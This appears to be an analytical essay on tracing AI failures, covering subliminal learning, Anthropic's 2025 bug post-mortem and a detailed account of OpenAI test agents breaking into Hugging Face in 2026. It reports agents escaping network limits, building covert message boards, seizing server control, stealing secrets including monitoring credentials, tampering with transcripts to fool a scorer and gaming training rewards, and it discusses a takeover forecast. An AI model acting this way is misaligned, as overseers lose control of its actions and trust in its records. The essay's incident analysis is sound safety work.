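Data can transmit a trait even when its content has nothing to do with that trait. In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues prompted a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that didn't fit the required format, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. After this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12%. Harmful tendencies also passed through numbers. This effect, which the researchers called subliminal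 learning, mostly failed to appear when the two models had different starting weights.

A short calculation shows why shared starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small change Δ. For any given input, this changes the teacher's output by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. A student that begins from the same weights and takes one small training step to imitate that output changes its own weights by about *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The part of this change that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to

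Δ · (*ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η*‖*J*Δ‖²

A square can't be negative, so to this approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The calculation covers only small steps and doesn't predict how strongly a love of owls will transfer, but it explains why someone reading the numbers may find nothing. The numbers' effect depends on which model produced them and which model learns from them. A developer that records which model generated each dataset would have a better chance of tracing the trait.

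Later in 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that much of the transfer depends on a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Ignoring those places during training removed most of the transfer, and even rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. But an investigator can find those places only by comparing teachers with different preferences, and someone who doesn't yet suspect a preference wouldn't know which teachers to compare.

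Removing data and retraining the model, as METR proposes, would test a suspected cause directly. If exactly one of a company's 1,000 datasets produces the bad behaviour, the company could find it in about ten rounds by removing half of the remaining candidates each time, retraining and checking whether the behaviour persists. But if two datasets can each produce the behaviour alone, it will persist when either one is removed, and the test could wrongly rule out both. The test also becomes unreliable if removing half the data makes the model too weak to produce the behaviour.

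In October 2026 OpenAI said that it had no satisfying explanation for why some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

### Several causes at once

Even ordinary software faults can be hard to trace when they overlap. In September 2025 Anthropic published a post-mortem of three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse that summer. One bug, which began on 5 August, initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines configured for much longer documents. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong machines.

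In late August, a configuration error on some servers also made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. At about the same time, new code for choosing each word triggered a fault in the software that prepares models to run on Google's chips. A workaround that Anthropic had added in December 2024 for a related problem had hidden this fault. Anthropic removed the workaround because engineers believed they had fixed the root cause.

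The bugs affected different models on different hardware at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. The fault on Google's chips could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could examine. The company's standard tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

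Software engineers usually test whether a change caused a problem by undoing it, but this test is weaker when several causes overlap. In the earlier example, a service's daily complaints typically vary by about 30. Suppose three bugs each add 20 complaints a day. The extra 60 will soon be noticeable, but fixing one bug lowers the total by only 20, which is less than the normal variation. Engineers may conclude that they fixed the wrong thing and put the bug back.

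The stray Thai characters made one bug easier to separate from the others, much as the rarity of the cancer helped doctors trace the effects of DES. Anthropic eventually identified all three bugs. It helped that its engineers could inspect the code and roll back each change without retraining a model, which investigators of misbehaving agents often can't do.

### Which human decision

Companies can often identify the human decisions behind a failure even when they can't explain the model's behaviour. OpenAI never established exactly how its reward signals combined to make GPT-4o flatter people, but it knew it had overruled its testers.

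A company that sells AI tools may also have an incentive to stop at an explanation that doesn't involve the AI. Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a register of incidents kept by a security vendor, describes an incident involving an AI tool in which a cost-tracking service at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, failed for 13 hours. AWS attributed the failure to access control, not the AI's autonomy, and then tightened permissions, required colleagues to review changes and gave staff more training. Those repairs seem sensible, but the permissions only determined what the agent could damage and don't explain why it took a damaging action.

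Outsiders usually can't check such explanations. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, Manifold Security has listed 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators didn't intend. The companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of them and the exact model and version in 12%. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Manifold sells AI security, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, and the figures depend on what it counts as full disclosure.

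The ledger also can't show how often companies found the cause, since some may have kept it private. More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, have proposed a shared framework that would require participants to disclose certain agent failures and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Without such disclosure, other companies using the same model may not know that a failure concerns them. Even if they do, they may not know whether to change the model, the permissions or the task.

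## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the three conditions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the tests to measure what the models could do. It kept long records of each agent's actions and written reasoning. Companies seldom have records this full when customers use their products, so this failure should have been easier than most to notice and trace.

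### Ten weeks of signals

In the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the story starts on 8 May. An agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, but it had no internet access. It tried to get access through a server that supplied software packages to OpenAI's agents. The attempt failed, though the agent left a file on the server. (OpenAI's own table of events lists a file that agents wrote there on 20 April, so the behaviour may have begun earlier.)

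Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Agents that found such notes began adding their own, and the server became an improvised message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. By 26 May, some agents had used the server to reach the internet.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to see what was happening.

| Date | What people saw | What OpenAI did |
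|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Disallowed the access |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test that was using the message board | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | The server had failed under heavy use, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Rebuilt the server, blocked the weakness and resumed testing on 7 July |
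| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in, which had taken place on 11–13 July | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about OpenAI's internal systems | Investigated and stopped the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials and found that some matched | Told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public a day later |

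According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, the ban in May didn't stop agents from exploiting weaknesses to reach the internet through May and June.

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research later examined the records at OpenAI's offices. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimated that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, but OpenAI had turned off the model's usual filters for the test.

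### Survivable, partly by luck

Hugging Face survived the intrusion and could replace the stolen credentials. The agents ran their own code in 41 places in its dataset-processing system and downloaded four private collections of the company's source code. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. This break-in never endangered society.

Some of this was the result of good design. Hugging Face noticed the intruders without any help from OpenAI and locked them out on 13 July. Its permissions had also blocked some of the agents' attempts to get further in. OpenAI could still switch its agents off, and did so once it understood what they had done. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

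But the attack had lost most of its force before Hugging Face acted. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. The eleven agents that METR's investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators were all gone by early that day. The investigators think some outside process probably killed the agents, but they don't know which one. If nobody meant to stop the attack, this was luck that OpenAI can't rely on next time.

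Hugging Face was also lucky that the agents were searching for information to help them pass a test. An intruder with the same access who wanted to destroy data could probably have done much more harm.

The incident inside OpenAI came closer to damaging people's ability to respond. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over part of the company's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool that had raised the alert a few hours earlier. If agents had disabled the tool before then, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

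### Seen and explained away

The break-in took nine days to detect, from 11 to 20 July. Counting from the first precursor on 8 May, detection took 73 days, but for most of that time somebody at OpenAI had seen part of the problem.

On 27 June the responders correctly connected the alert to a hacking test and found the message board, but they didn't see that this mattered. OpenAI hasn't published their reasoning, but an alert about hacking during a hacking test has an obvious innocent explanation. Eight days later, the leaders handling the server failure were deciding whether to resume testing without knowing about the message board or seeing why it was important that agents were communicating.

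Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley described a similar mistake in 2008. They asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission, who made the same decisions in every version of the story. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. People judged the lucky manager much more like the successful one than like the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk than people who didn't. Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague later found that people become more careful if they see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and less careful if they see it as one that they avoided.

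OpenAI had several near misses of this kind. On 26 May, agents in unrelated research had used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face's site. Nothing terrible followed, so each event could look like a small fault in a system that was working. The research on near misses doesn't prove that OpenAI's responders reasoned this way, but it shows that recording more near misses won't help much if people take them as good news.

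The decision of 27 June looks worse in hindsight than it may have seemed at the time. Responders see many alerts, and most turn out to be harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that one such alert in fifty would lead to a serious break-in. Stopping the test every time would interrupt fifty tests to prevent one break-in. That still seems worthwhile, because a company can restart a test but can't undo a break-in.

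The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its servers. It treated this mainly as a fault in the server, so it blocked the weakness and removed the shared password that agents had used. Less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents had found another way to the internet, and by the end of 8 July they had a new message board too. The research model had done some of its training while the old board and the internet access were available, so wiping the server didn't remove what the model had learned. In Bouke's terms, OpenAI had made attempts less likely to succeed but not less frequent.

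OpenAI has since said that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but a company that improves its monitoring after an incident should expect it to catch that incident, so this doesn't show that it would catch a new one. An alert also reached the responders on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and did not prevent it.

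### Tracing the failure

Neither company could tell on its own whose system was responsible. Hugging Face knew which credentials the intruder had taken, but apparently not who the intruder was. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. When the two companies compared their findings, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and it recognised the address of OpenAI's server and the account where the agents had kept the files.

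The immediate cause is also fairly clear. The hacking test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a particular weakness in a program and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of its tasks are impossible, because the weakness can't be exploited in that way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22% of the tasks, but they made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. To compare a single unsolved task with a single solved one, we have to divide by the number of tasks of each type:

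(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. Stuck agents seem to have found one another while looking for a way around the task.

The ratio probably overstates the effect of being stuck, because an impossible task also gives an agent more time to explore. Agents joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer. "Unsolved" is also an imperfect measure of "impossible". METR's report cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited as intended. If the same share applies to the tasks, agents had found correct answers to at least 70 impossible ones in some other way. OpenAI wouldn't have noticed, since its scoring didn't check how an agent had obtained the answer.

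Removing the impossible tasks might have prevented this break-in, but it wouldn't have removed the root cause. The agents that first misused the server in May were doing quite different work and were blocked by missing files. People will always give agents some tasks they can't complete.

OpenAI therefore searched its training records for the source of the habit. It found that agents had increasingly cheated and probed their surroundings during training runs that contributed to the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. In one task, an agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded. Unauthorised messages between agents didn't become much more common overall, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data, became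 much more common. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training in which agents were meant to collaborate through an official tool.

These trends fit OpenAI's explanation, but retraining the model without the tasks that rewarded such behaviour would be a stronger test. OpenAI tested a different cause directly by repeating the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software from its products. With these in place, agents' tendency to compromise other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The experiment changed the instructions and the software together, so it doesn't separate their effects. Instructions alone don't always work. In July, agents told to use only the intended weakness spent enormous effort getting around that rule.

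The two reports give different reasons for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI described the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR's investigators found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

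METR's explanation is more convincing, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. It also implies that hiding the answers better would have done little to stop these agents.

The human decisions are the least well explained. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contains almost none of the agents' words and none of its employees' reasoning. He also thought OpenAI treated the problem as more ordinary than it was. METR's report includes many of the agents' words, but nobody has published the employees' reasoning, so other companies can't learn why competent people looked at the message board on 27 June and let the test continue.

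### Six days inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research were unusually open about the limits of their investigation. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company twice invited them back with more data, and they spent six days there in total. Each return visit substantially changed their account. According to Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, they discovered only on the second-to-last day that the agents had tampered with their own transcripts, so the two-day visit first planned would have missed the tampering.

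The investigators agreed with OpenAI to cover seven questions and a period that ended on 13 July. This scope left out OpenAI's response and several things that METR had wanted such investigations to cover, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems or run the research model. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although they said that they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

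The records had problems too. They gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents ran one command but made it look as if they had run another. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests meant to help fool the scorer, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler changes, which would be designed to be harder to find.

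Many of the transcripts were also too long for people to read, so the investigators analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that took them some time to catch, and it tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

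These limits affect some findings more than others. The messages directly show that the agents communicated on a huge scale. The agents' goals are less certain because the evidence for them passed through a model that may have interpreted their behavior too charitably.

### A lesson learned, or a last warning?

OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot for us and the world", as quoted in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. People who believe AI developers can learn from failures in deployment can point to the changes that followed. OpenAI began reading agents' written reasoning during training and testing, having previously concentrated on its staff's use of coding agents. Under its new rules, staff should pause the work if they receive a serious alert and can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Other developers searched their own records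 and found similar failures.

In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators will get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they give evaluators less access than employees have, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised the same access.

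California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as blaming a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem. No court has ruled on the claims.

Cotra was more pessimistic. In August she wrote, speaking for herself, that the incident might be the last clear warning people get. She felt that it was more than halfway from the cheating researchers had known about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and bring newer models into the operation, while the company handed more of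 its work to agents.

Nobody can measure how close an incident comes to a takeover, and the six months in Cotra's forecast don't end until February 2027. Her argument about warnings is stronger. The agents in July set off alarms, overloaded a server and wrote down what they were doing in plain language, without trying to hide from people. Quieter agents might have given OpenAI none of the signals in the table, just as subtler flattery might have kept GPT-4o's users from complaining. Hugging Face also had its own security staff and good reason to report a break-in. If agents hid inside the company that made them, there might be no outside victim to notice.

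So OpenAI may have learned a lot from this incident but still be unprepared for one in which the agents try to avoid attention.

### What had come back by December

Since the intrusion, OpenAI has been searching its old records for similar cases. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the search covers billions of test and training runs and uncovered the break-in at the Australian portal. Daily Pakistan's *ChatGPT Privacy Scare as over Users Pictures Leaked by OpenAI AI Agents* reported roughly two dozen cases by mid-September. By November, OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The two totals may count different things, and the increase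 could easily come from more searching.

OpenAI's search reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day, or at least $15 million a month. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing in their six days, less than the cost of one day of OpenAI's search. Stopping one test on 27 June would almost certainly have cost less than either.

An incident on 20 September gives some indication of whether the repairs worked. An agent in training was trying to identify the writer of a blog post when it got past the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this after about 15 minutes, and that a person began to review it three minutes later. That is much faster than the earlier nine days. But the run continued for about two and a half hours before anyone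 stopped it, even though the new rules gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a real problem.

OpenAI then suspended training of its most advanced models and decided not to train the model involved any further. It also found other agents that had reached outside services in the same way, and its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of these cases. In some of them, the agent had tried and failed to get certain information, and the alert was read as a failed attempt to get out, although the agent had already contacted systems outside the test.
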